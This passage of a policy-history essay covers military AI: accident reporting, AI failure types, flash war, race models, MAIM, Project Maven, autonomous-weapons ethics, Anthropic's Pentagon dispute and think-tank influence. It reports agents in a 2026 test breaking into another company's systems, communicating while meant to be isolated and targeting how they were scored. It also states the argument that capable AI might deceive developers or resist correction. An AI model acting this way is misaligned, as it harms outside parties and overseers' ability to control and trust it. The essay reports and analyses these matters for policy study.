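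There are precedents for agreements to report accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to an unintended nuclear explosion. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 shows the risk of relying on goodwill, because Soviet officials said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Within months, governments agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents.

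AI accidents may be harder to report than nuclear ones. Other countries can measure radiation that crosses their borders, but a government can often hide a software failure. A rival might also learn from an honest report how to cause the same failure.

Danzig also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny, for whom Allen and Chan wrote the Belfer study, used before starting new programs at IARPA. It covered how quickly a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether Americans would regret having developed it if someone stole it, how foreign intelligence services might misread the program, and whether defenses could come first. The timing is useful because a program does not yet have a budget or supporters. But the agency was checking its own plans, and a director who wanted to go ahead could do so regardless of the answers.

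### The failures CNAS listed

While the Belfer study had recommended safety organizations, the CNAS primer explained to policymakers what could go wrong inside an AI system, using mostly civilian examples.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal omits something important | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase (a thought experiment) |
| The system exploits a loophole in its goal | A Tetris program paused the game so that it would never lose |
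| Training data do not match real use | Amazon's Alexa searched for adult content after a toddler asked for a song |
| The system does something unexpected | Knight Capital's software made 4 million wrong trades in 45 minutes, losing $460 million |
| Several systems interact badly | Two pricing programs pushed a textbook to more than $23 million |
| The user misunderstands the system | An Air France jet crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board |
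| Someone corrupts what the system learns | Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist remarks |
| Someone deceives a finished system | An image classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle |

The primer took the vase example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and other AI researchers. It also gave a military equivalent, in which a program that defends a network might learn that people are a major source of malicious software and lock them out.

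CNAS did not expect governments to wait for researchers to solve these problems, because people had kept using computers despite hacking and AI was similarly attractive. The primer recommended that the government spend more on safety research and warned that the world could become quite hazardous if AI improved faster than AI safety and nations raced to deploy it.

### Flash war

The textbook pricing incident in the table shows how two simple programs can produce an absurd result without either one malfunctioning. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 0.998 times the first's, to be slightly cheaper. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27 × 0.998, or 1.267. At that rate, a $100 price passes $23 million in about 52 rounds.

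Automated traders can set off a stock market crash in seconds by reacting to one another. Paul Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) argues that armies' automated systems might escalate a conflict in the same way before anyone could intervene. The paper calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crashes.

Suppose two rivals use software to defend their military networks. One program probes some suspicious traffic, and the other classifies the probe as an attack and disables the server it came from. The first program classifies this as the start of a larger attack and responds more strongly. Both programs have followed their rules, and the officers in charge learn of the exchange only after it has done serious damage.

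Stock exchanges limit crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. According to the CNAS primer, more than 1,200 of these halts occurred in a single day in 2015. Scharre noted that battlefields have no equivalent. No authority can stop two armies at once the way an exchange can stop every trader, and a pause would help whichever side was losing.

The comparison has limits because a trade takes effect immediately, while ships and most missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, which gives people some time to intervene. Flash war is most plausible in cyberspace and electronic warfare, where actions also take effect immediately. No flash war is known to have occurred, but few armed forces have let software choose major responses, so the idea has had little testing in practice.

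In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for CNAS, Scharre (2016) also studied failures within a single army. He warned that a faulty autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons with the same software could have the same fault, so an army might lose control of many of them together. Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time.

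### What safety researchers feared

Researchers who used the safety framing also studied ordinary failures, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others worried mainly about whether very capable systems would pursue the goals their makers intended. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) present the argument for this concern to readers in international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

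Developers train a system by rewarding its behavior, but they cannot easily tell why it behaves that way. Many goals could lead to the same behavior in training and to different behavior afterward. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it has more power and resources and nobody switches it off. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore deceive its developers or resist correction, without being hostile to them.

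Rendall and colleagues do not treat this outcome as certain. They quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar concludes that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

Danzig expected the American security establishment to lose control of particular things it had made, but he thought other people and institutions would keep functioning and could limit the damage. In the safety researchers' worst case, humanity as a whole loses control to AI.

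Danzig and Bostrom also had different periods in mind. Danzig was writing about technologies that were already arriving, and expected a series of accidents from which a well-prepared country could recover, so it made sense to plan for the aftermath. Bostrom and others were looking years or decades ahead, to systems whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to recover, which would make such planning useless.

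In 2018 Danzig had better evidence than the safety researchers, because the accidents he described had already happened, while they had to argue about machines that did not exist. The stakes were much higher, though, if the safety researchers were right. Security scholars' views were generally closer to Danzig's. The introduction to the *Policy Roundtable* of 2020 attributed some of AI's biggest effects on peace to people trusting algorithms with decisions, rather than to superintelligence.

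Both groups thought that racing weakens precautions. They agreed less about whether national leadership was part of the remedy. The CNAS primer called for the United States to exploit AI and make it safer, and treated these goals as compatible, while Danzig warned that progress toward superiority would increase the risk of accidents. Safety researchers were also divided, because a leading country might have time to be careful, but competing for the lead could use up that time. The two groups did talk to each other. Danzig presented his report at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and discussed it with the director, Allan Dafoe.

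### The rhetoric of a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the best-known early case against racing. Written in November 2017, shortly after China's plan and Putin's remark, it distinguishes the dangers of calling AI development a race, of an actual race, and of winning one.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if there is no race. Officials who think they are in one will see safety rules as obstacles and may treat foreign researchers as enemies. They may also start a real race with a country that was not competing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also argued that a race makes technical precautions less likely, whether it is real or "a mere narrative".

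The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a useful comparison. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. By the time officials established this, the belief had helped build support for a large American missile program, which gave Soviet leaders a real American advantage to fear.

In a real race, each competitor has reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict rises. Winning might also give one government or company enormous power. An American victory would not necessarily solve this problem, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the United States.

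One reply is that rivalry exists whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agreed, writing that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's. American officials would not change Chinese policy by dropping the word "race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* rejected the stricter term "arms race" because military spending on AI was too small, but rejecting the term does not end the competition.

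But countries can compete without racing toward the same goal. China's 2017 plan was about industry, and Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote a later essay in which Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted nearly all of that story.

Some of those who made the argument about China stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen argues that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance". Such an interest is a reason to ask for evidence about China from people with less to gain, though it does not make the argument wrong.

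The other reply is that a lead makes caution possible. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argued instead that faster development could improve stability. If the uncertain years before general AI are the most dangerous, there is a case for getting through them quickly. Miles Brundage replied in the same collection that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

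### A simple model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem. A simplified version has two countries, one of them ahead by an amount *L*. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so each country loses *s* units of progress. The country that is ahead after this loss builds the AI.

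A country gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* points if its rival does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The variable *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, a country does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards losing as no better than disaster.

The country behind can overtake the leader by choosing a level of safety just below *s* − *L*, which gives it almost *s* − *L* points. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) points. It does better by overtaking when *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* is greater than *L*/*e*. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the other country a reason to overtake is therefore *L*/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

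Suppose the lead is 0.2 and hostility is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is at least 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, its rival would expect 0.3 points from losing and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so the rival would cut its own safety and overtake.

Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the limit to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. Halving hostility to 0.25 has the same effect. Within this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a lead makes caution possible, and critics of racing are right that hostility removes it. The two effects can also cancel out. If the United States raised its lead to 0.3 in a way that raised hostility to 0.75, the limit would still be 0.4.

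The model simplifies by assuming that both countries understand the danger, that only one can win and that they cannot make a treaty. If the leading country underestimated the danger, it might use none of its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues have this worry about the Trump administration, which announced that it would pursue global dominance in AI but showed little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

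*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race. People who favor racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, an American official should not assume that China would behave the same way whether or not the United States races.

An article in Lawfare proposes that having the most capable systems should not be enough to make a country the leader in AI. In the model, this change would help if a country gained as much from safer AI as from faster AI. Customers may reward safety in that way, but a general who fears a surprise attack may not.

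### Superintelligence Strategy and its critics

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) combined the safety and security framings. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They listed loss of control as a threat to national security alongside rival states and terrorists, because an AI that escaped control in one country could endanger every other.

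Their main proposal was "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which rivals would respond to a project aimed at dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape its makers' control. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this deterrence already existed and suggested ways to keep it stable, such as making data centers more transparent, building them far from cities and making clear how each side would escalate.

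This was a change from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), with Hendrycks as lead author, which had described the AI race as a trap in which each competitor follows its short-term interest and everyone ends up worse off. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that voluntary pauses by companies could not end the race, and proposed using threats to restrain it. They also wanted states to use AI to strengthen their armies and economies.

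Those aims are in tension, because a country that builds many data centers to be competitive may appear to its rival to be making a bid for dominance. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack it can usually see, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is. As with RAND's tracking systems, a false belief could be enough to start a conflict.

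Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's program. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centers over activity that looks harmless. But a government might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat of an attack may therefore be least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

Danzig's work also suggests that accidents and sabotage can look alike. Training runs on thousands of chips fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an accidental failure and respond.

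MAIM does have an advantage over proposals that depend on trust, since it needs only that each side fear the other. But Rendall and colleagues prefer cooperation on safety research, which they think might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Danzig recommended something similar in 2018. Such cooperation also helps in the simple model, where a safer method that takes less time lets both countries be more careful without falling behind.

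### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Other AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. METR, an outside evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face incident in August. It reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

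Much of this fits Danzig's forecast. The systems were new, complex and opaque, and they interacted in ways their makers had not planned. The makers were among the most expert organizations in the world, and human supervision did not prevent the break-ins. Outsiders bore some of the consequences, as Danzig had warned.

The incidents also fit the safety framing. The CNAS primer had mentioned a program that got a perfect score by deleting the files with the correct answers. The agents of 2026 were far more capable, but they too paid attention to how their work was graded. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. "Error" describes that behavior poorly, so Danzig's contrast between error and malevolence needs a third possibility, a system that pursues its task by means its makers have forbidden.

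The incidents are weaker evidence about the worst fears on either side. The agents did not take lasting control of anything important, and people could stop and investigate them. The incidents also do not show how often such failures occur, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and can report only the failures they notice.

Danzig's forecast was about the American national security establishment, but these incidents involved companies testing their own products. Companies race for customers and investors more than for military advantage, so the incidents do not show that the pursuit of military superiority causes accidents. The false intelligence report that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship is a closer case, because an armed force acted on AI-assisted information it had not checked. Similar military failures may have remained secret. Danzig's forecast also gave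 no dates or rates, so it is easy to confirm and hard to refute.

Others can at least learn from the companies' disclosures, as aviation did from accident reports. It is much less clear that governments are ready to use them. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warned that people detect AI incidents too late, that the capacity to respond exists in documents but not in practice, and that it is hard to give companies a reason to disclose what went wrong.

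## Ethical objections to military AI

Danzig and the safety researchers worried about systems that go wrong. Many opponents of military AI objected on ethical grounds that would remain even if every system worked as intended, and they raised questions mostly absent from the security studies.

### What the security studies mostly left out

An analyst can study whether a weapon brings an advantage without asking whether using it would be wrong. But soldiers may not shoot prisoners, even if that would help them win. Opponents of autonomous weapons think it is likewise wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if doing so brings an advantage. They argue that a machine does not understand death, so however accurately it selects targets, it treats the person it kills as an object to sort.

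The argument from dignity does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots, which feel no fear or anger, might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If Arkin is right, people who object on grounds of dignity alone would have to accept more civilian deaths so that humans make the decision to kill. That is a lot to accept, and most campaigners also rely on other arguments.

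One objection, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made in *Killer Robots* (2007), concerns who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongfully. If the weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered, the programmers could say they had warned the army that the system was unpredictable, and the commander could say that the machine chose the target. Nobody could meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death.

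The usual reply is that the commander who sends out the weapon is responsible, as with an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. This works if the commander could have foreseen the mistake, but it works less well for a learning system whose mistakes surprise even its makers. Armies already do not always hold people to account, and autonomous weapons would widen that gap. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The US government later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault, and the captain received a medal for his service in command.

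### RAND's study of bias

The ethics framing also had supporters inside the security think tanks. A year before RAND published its nuclear study, its researchers Osoba and Welser warned in *An Intelligence in Our Image* that algorithms had gained an undeserved "aura of objectivity and infallibility." According to Route Fifty's *Looking for AI without the bias* (2017), they traced many of AI's shortcomings to people's biases. A system that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them, and officials may trust the result more because a computer produced it.

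Security scholars usually treated bias as a defect in a tool. In the introduction to their 2020 roundtable, Horowitz and colleagues cited a study of a common program for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The program was 45% more likely to give higher risk scores to black defendants than to white ones. They worried that similar bias could stop military systems from working effectively and safely, and described safety as "another way of saying effectiveness."

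Effectiveness and fairness overlap, but improving one does not always improve the other. In a hypothetical example, software screens a million people for militants and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 900,000 people in the majority and 5% of the 100,000 in a minority. That makes 4,500 mistakes in the majority and 5,000 in the minority, so a tenth of the population suffers more than half of the mistakes. An update then cuts the majority's error rate to 0.2%. Total mistakes fall from 9,500 to 6,800, which makes the tool more effective, but the minority still suffers 5,000 of them, now about 74% of the total.

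An army that wants effective software will correct some biases but may leave others alone, especially if the people it wrongly flags are foreigners who cannot vote or easily sue. Surveillance has the same problem, because the agency benefits while the harm falls on the people it watches, who may never learn of it.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

By 2017, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven that April to automate some of this work. According to CNAS, neural networks classified images in the video to help people process it, but could not understand the broader context. Such a program might find a truck but not be able to tell whether it carried fighters or farm workers. Global News reported that the Pentagon wanted to turn its data into "actionable intelligence".

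Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology. Many employees learned of this only in early 2018 and wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai to object. The New York Times reported in April that more than 3,100 had signed, and the total later passed 4,000. The signers asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". They also argued, in a passage reproduced in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, that Google could not pass moral responsibility for its work on to others.

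Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the technology would not serve lethal purposes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*, the company said it had only helped recognize images in drone footage. The employees answered that recognizing people and vehicles is a step toward striking them.

Hundreds of academics supported the Google employees in a letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who campaigned with them, asked whether a company with intimate access to billions of people's lives should strengthen one country's military dominance. This objection applied to Google more than to an ordinary arms maker because most of Google's users live outside the United States.

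About a dozen Google employees resigned in May. In June Google said it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019, and on June 7 it published principles for its AI work. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Google also said it would keep working with the military, as the sociologist Antonio Casilli noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). The principles left unclear whether software like Maven's counted as a weapon.

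The signatories were only about 5% of the workforce. They probably succeeded because AI experts were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But Maven continued under other contractors, including the data company Palantir. In 2024 an American military official told Bloomberg that the system had helped to identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East, as the employees had predicted it would.

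### Engineers' responsibility and the government's claim

CNAS had listed cooperation between companies and government as a possible element of national power, and judged that China had an edge in it. A company's reluctance to cooperate can only be a weakness in those terms, but viewed as an ethical objection it might be a useful check, like a doctor's refusal to take part in torture.

The best argument for the employees is that they could control their work only before they handed it over. Once the Pentagon had the software, they could not see how it used the results, let alone object. If they expected the software to contribute to wrongful killings, their only effective choice was to refuse to build it. They are still responsible even if someone else might do the work, just as a driver cannot excuse helping in a robbery by saying that the gang would have found another driver.

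The employees also made a weaker argument, that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the project "any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). This argument concerns the company's reputation, and a shareholder might make it too.

The government's case is that citizens elect it to defend them and can remove it if it fights unjustly, but have no such power over Google's engineers. If a few thousand experts can deny the armed forces a technology, they make defense policy for everyone without having to answer for the results. Refusing may also lead to more deaths. Robert Work, who had led CNAS before joining the Pentagon, argued in 2018 that the analysis Google was abandoning might save hundreds of American or allied troops. Better image recognition might also spare civilians whom a tired analyst would mistake for fighters.

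A government has a right to defend its citizens, but in peacetime that right does not entitle it to a particular engineer's work. Engineers may refuse the work but have no right to stop others from doing it. These rights conflict seriously only when nobody else can do the work. In 2018 other companies could, so the employees' refusal did little to limit what the elected government could do.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

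Human Rights Watch and other groups started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to seek a treaty that would keep decisions to kill under meaningful human control. Governments began discussing the issue in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs.

Public opinion favored the campaign. In polls cited in the 2020 roundtable, 74% of South Koreans, 72% of Germans and 52% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg worried that such differences between countries could strain alliances. Campaigners saw public opposition as a reason for a ban, since the laws of war refer to "the dictates of the public conscience". But the opposition may not be firm. In an earlier survey experiment, Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons if they read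 that these would protect American troops.

Security analysts had three main replies, about definition, verification and military incentive.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That covers some missile defenses that navies have used for decades, so a broad ban would prohibit weapons that few people want to give up. A narrow ban might prohibit nothing. For example, China proposed a definition in 2018 that would cover only weapons that are impossible to switch off, which no army wants. To avoid this problem, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit where and how armies use the rest.

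A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because a drone that needs a person's approval to fire can differ from one that does not by only a line of code. Counting drones would therefore not show whether an army was complying. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favored a ban, proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the human decision. An army would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record at the time, so that inspectors could later check whether anyone had altered it. This would expose altered records but not attacks that the army left out. Still, most governments think the treaty against biological weapons is worth having, even though it has no inspectors.

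Events have given the most support to the analysts' point about incentive. Jamming in Ukraine has increased the usefulness of drones that can finish an attack on their own. Edward Geist, who later co-wrote RAND's nuclear study, argued in 2016 that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that governments should manage it instead.

Governments have accepted bans on weapons they could do without. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them, while still allowing lasers that measure distance. Governments find it harder to keep bans on useful weapons. The great powers let the 1899 ban on bombing from the air lapse. In 1997 most countries banned antipersonnel mines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave that treaty because they feared Russia.

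### The Pentagon's ethical principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended them after 15 months of consultation. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired this board of outside advisers.

| Principle | What the Pentagon promised |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI |
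| Equitable | The department will take steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff will understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data |
| Reliable | Each system will have well-defined uses, and the department will test it for them |
| Governable | Staff will be able to turn off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

The first two principles respond to ethical concerns about responsibility and bias, and the last two to concerns about safety. The Pentagon could accept all five without giving up any advantage it wanted, because weapons that nobody understands or can switch off are bad for the military too. It could also show the principles to engineers who had sympathized with the Google protest.

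Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had helped write the academics' letter to Google, worried that the exercise was "ethics-washing" and said the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. More importantly, the Pentagon's five principles do not prohibit any use of AI. They cover how to build and operate a system, but not whether to have one. An autonomous weapon that hunts people could meet all five if the army tested it well and kept a way to turn it off. The principles do not mention privacy, and they provide no outside body to enforce them. They may still help inside the department, where a test engineer can cite them to delay a system that isn't ready.

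### Google drops its weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had promised not to pursue, which included weapons. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google employees had resisted this security framing seven years earlier.

Google's new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has weighed risks and benefits well, though they could have caught it breaking a promise not to build weapons.

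Other companies had also moved closer to the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described government records of the military's close relationship with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But in February 2026, more than 100 Google workers asked for limits on the military's use of the company's Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

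The limits those workers wanted resembled those of Anthropic, whose contracts prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. But in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said that the company had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

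Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives a timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Amodei refused on February 26. The following week Hegseth declared Anthropic's model, Claude, a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

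The Pentagon had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Grantham-Philips (2026) explained these powers in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the military could not do without Claude and the other that Claude was too dangerous to use.

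Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about safety. He said that AI was "not reliable enough to power" them, so this objection will weaken if AI becomes reliable. His objection to mass surveillance was about rights, and it becomes stronger as AI improves because better AI makes it cheaper to watch everyone.

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would have left the limits to the law instead of a company. American law does not specifically ban autonomous weapons, and the main American limits on them are Pentagon policies, like the 2020 principles, which a defense secretary can rewrite. The demand would therefore have let the Pentagon loosen many of the limits on its own.

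Two courts disagreed over whether the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that it had. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, and rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

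That concern is reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance what software will refuse to do. It justifies keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, which the appeals court allowed. It is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, which Lin blocked. Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) that seventeen former officials from both parties still thought the appeals ruling went too far and warned that it would "threaten all defense contractors". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it.

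### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments were discussing international limits on autonomous weapons while the courts considered limits set by one company. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. The United States preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

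The 128 parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the conference in Geneva. On November 21 the countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. The conference president told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should identify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones governments can regulate, an approach close to the Red Cross's.

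Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of UN talks on AI weapons a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it "watered-down", in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because governments now have a deadline for producing a text, but Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028. Activists quoted in the same report said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread. These drones could spread during the two-year wait.

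States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty without the main military powers, as happened with landmines. It would not bind the countries building the most advanced weapons, but it might still affect them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but its forces hardly used antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

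## How the security framing reached governments and research agendas

Some of the people behind the studies of 2017 and 2018 later took government posts, and several policies they had recommended were in place within a few years, but this does not prove that the studies caused those policies. A citation shows that a writer knew of a study, shared authorship shows that two groups worked on an idea together, and a job change shows that someone had a chance to act on it. If two documents only say similar things at about the same time, their writers may have been responding to the same events.

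### Where the authors went

| Person | Connection with the studies | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Commissioned the Belfer study at IARPA | First director of Georgetown's CSET, 2019; White House technology adviser, 2021; president of RAND, 2022 |
| Greg Allen | Co-wrote the Belfer study and two CNAS reports | Director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; CSIS, from 2022 |
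| Robert Work | Wrote the preface to the CNAS primer | Vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2021 |
| Michael Horowitz | Co-wrote the CNAS series | Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, 2022 to 2025 |

Horowitz's career has the clearest link to a particular policy. He ran the Pentagon office in charge of policy on autonomous weapons when the Pentagon revised its directive on them in January 2023. Paul Scharre had helped write the original 2012 directive before joining CNAS. The new version kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and added the Pentagon's ethical principles. This continuity suggests that the Pentagon influenced CNAS at least as much as the reverse.

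Work also moved in both directions between government and CNAS. He had championed the Third Offset as deputy defense secretary, and he brought those ideas to CNAS when he left office. Governments usually hire people whose views they already like, so a list of appointments is good evidence that think-tank staff had access to government, but only weak evidence that they changed officials' views.

At the Joint AI Center, Allen had a chance to test one of the Belfer study's lessons, that a safety organization needs enough authority to win bureaucratic fights. The center, which the Pentagon created in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces, also coordinated work on the ethical principles. But it couldn't sign its own contracts until Congress granted it that power in January 2021. A year later the Pentagon began merging the center into a larger office for data and AI.

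### The CNAS task force and the Commission

CNAS launched an 18-month task force on AI and national security on March 15, 2018, with Work and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University as co-chairs. In CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of the launch briefing, Work says AI is as important as the space race was in the Cold War and calls for the United States to create a national AI agency, much as it created NASA.

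Amir Husain, a member of the task force, told reporters that the Chinese "are spending $150 billion" in 2030 and asked whether the United States should spend $175 billion instead of its current $1.2 billion. But $150 billion was China's target for the size of its core AI industry, as CNAS correctly described it in July. Husain compared that target with a government budget, which made China look 125 times more committed. He ran SparkCognition, a company that sold AI to the US Air Force and would probably have gained from higher spending.

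The task force was only three months old when the Pentagon created the Joint AI Center, so it is unlikely to have prompted that decision. In its July report, CNAS linked the Pentagon's growing interest in AI to warnings from two official advisory boards, the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Science Board. CNAS and the Pentagon appear to have developed similar ideas at the same time.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a closer connection with CNAS, through its members. Representative Elise Stefanik proposed the Commission in March 2018, before CNAS published its July report, and Congress included it in a defense act that became law in August. Both co-chairs of the CNAS task force became commissioners. So did Matheny and two chief executives of In-Q-Tel, one current and one former. In-Q-Tel was the investment firm for which Allen and Chan had wanted more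 support. Eric Schmidt, who had spoken at a CNAS summit on AI in November 2017, chaired the Commission.

Five of the 15 seats went to people from the task force, IARPA or In-Q-Tel. Congress had recognized on its own that AI mattered for security, but it relied heavily on people connected to the think tanks to decide how to respond.

### Georgetown's center and its funder

CSET opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had become interested in AI mainly because it was concerned about catastrophic risks. Helen Toner left the foundation to help Matheny set up the center.

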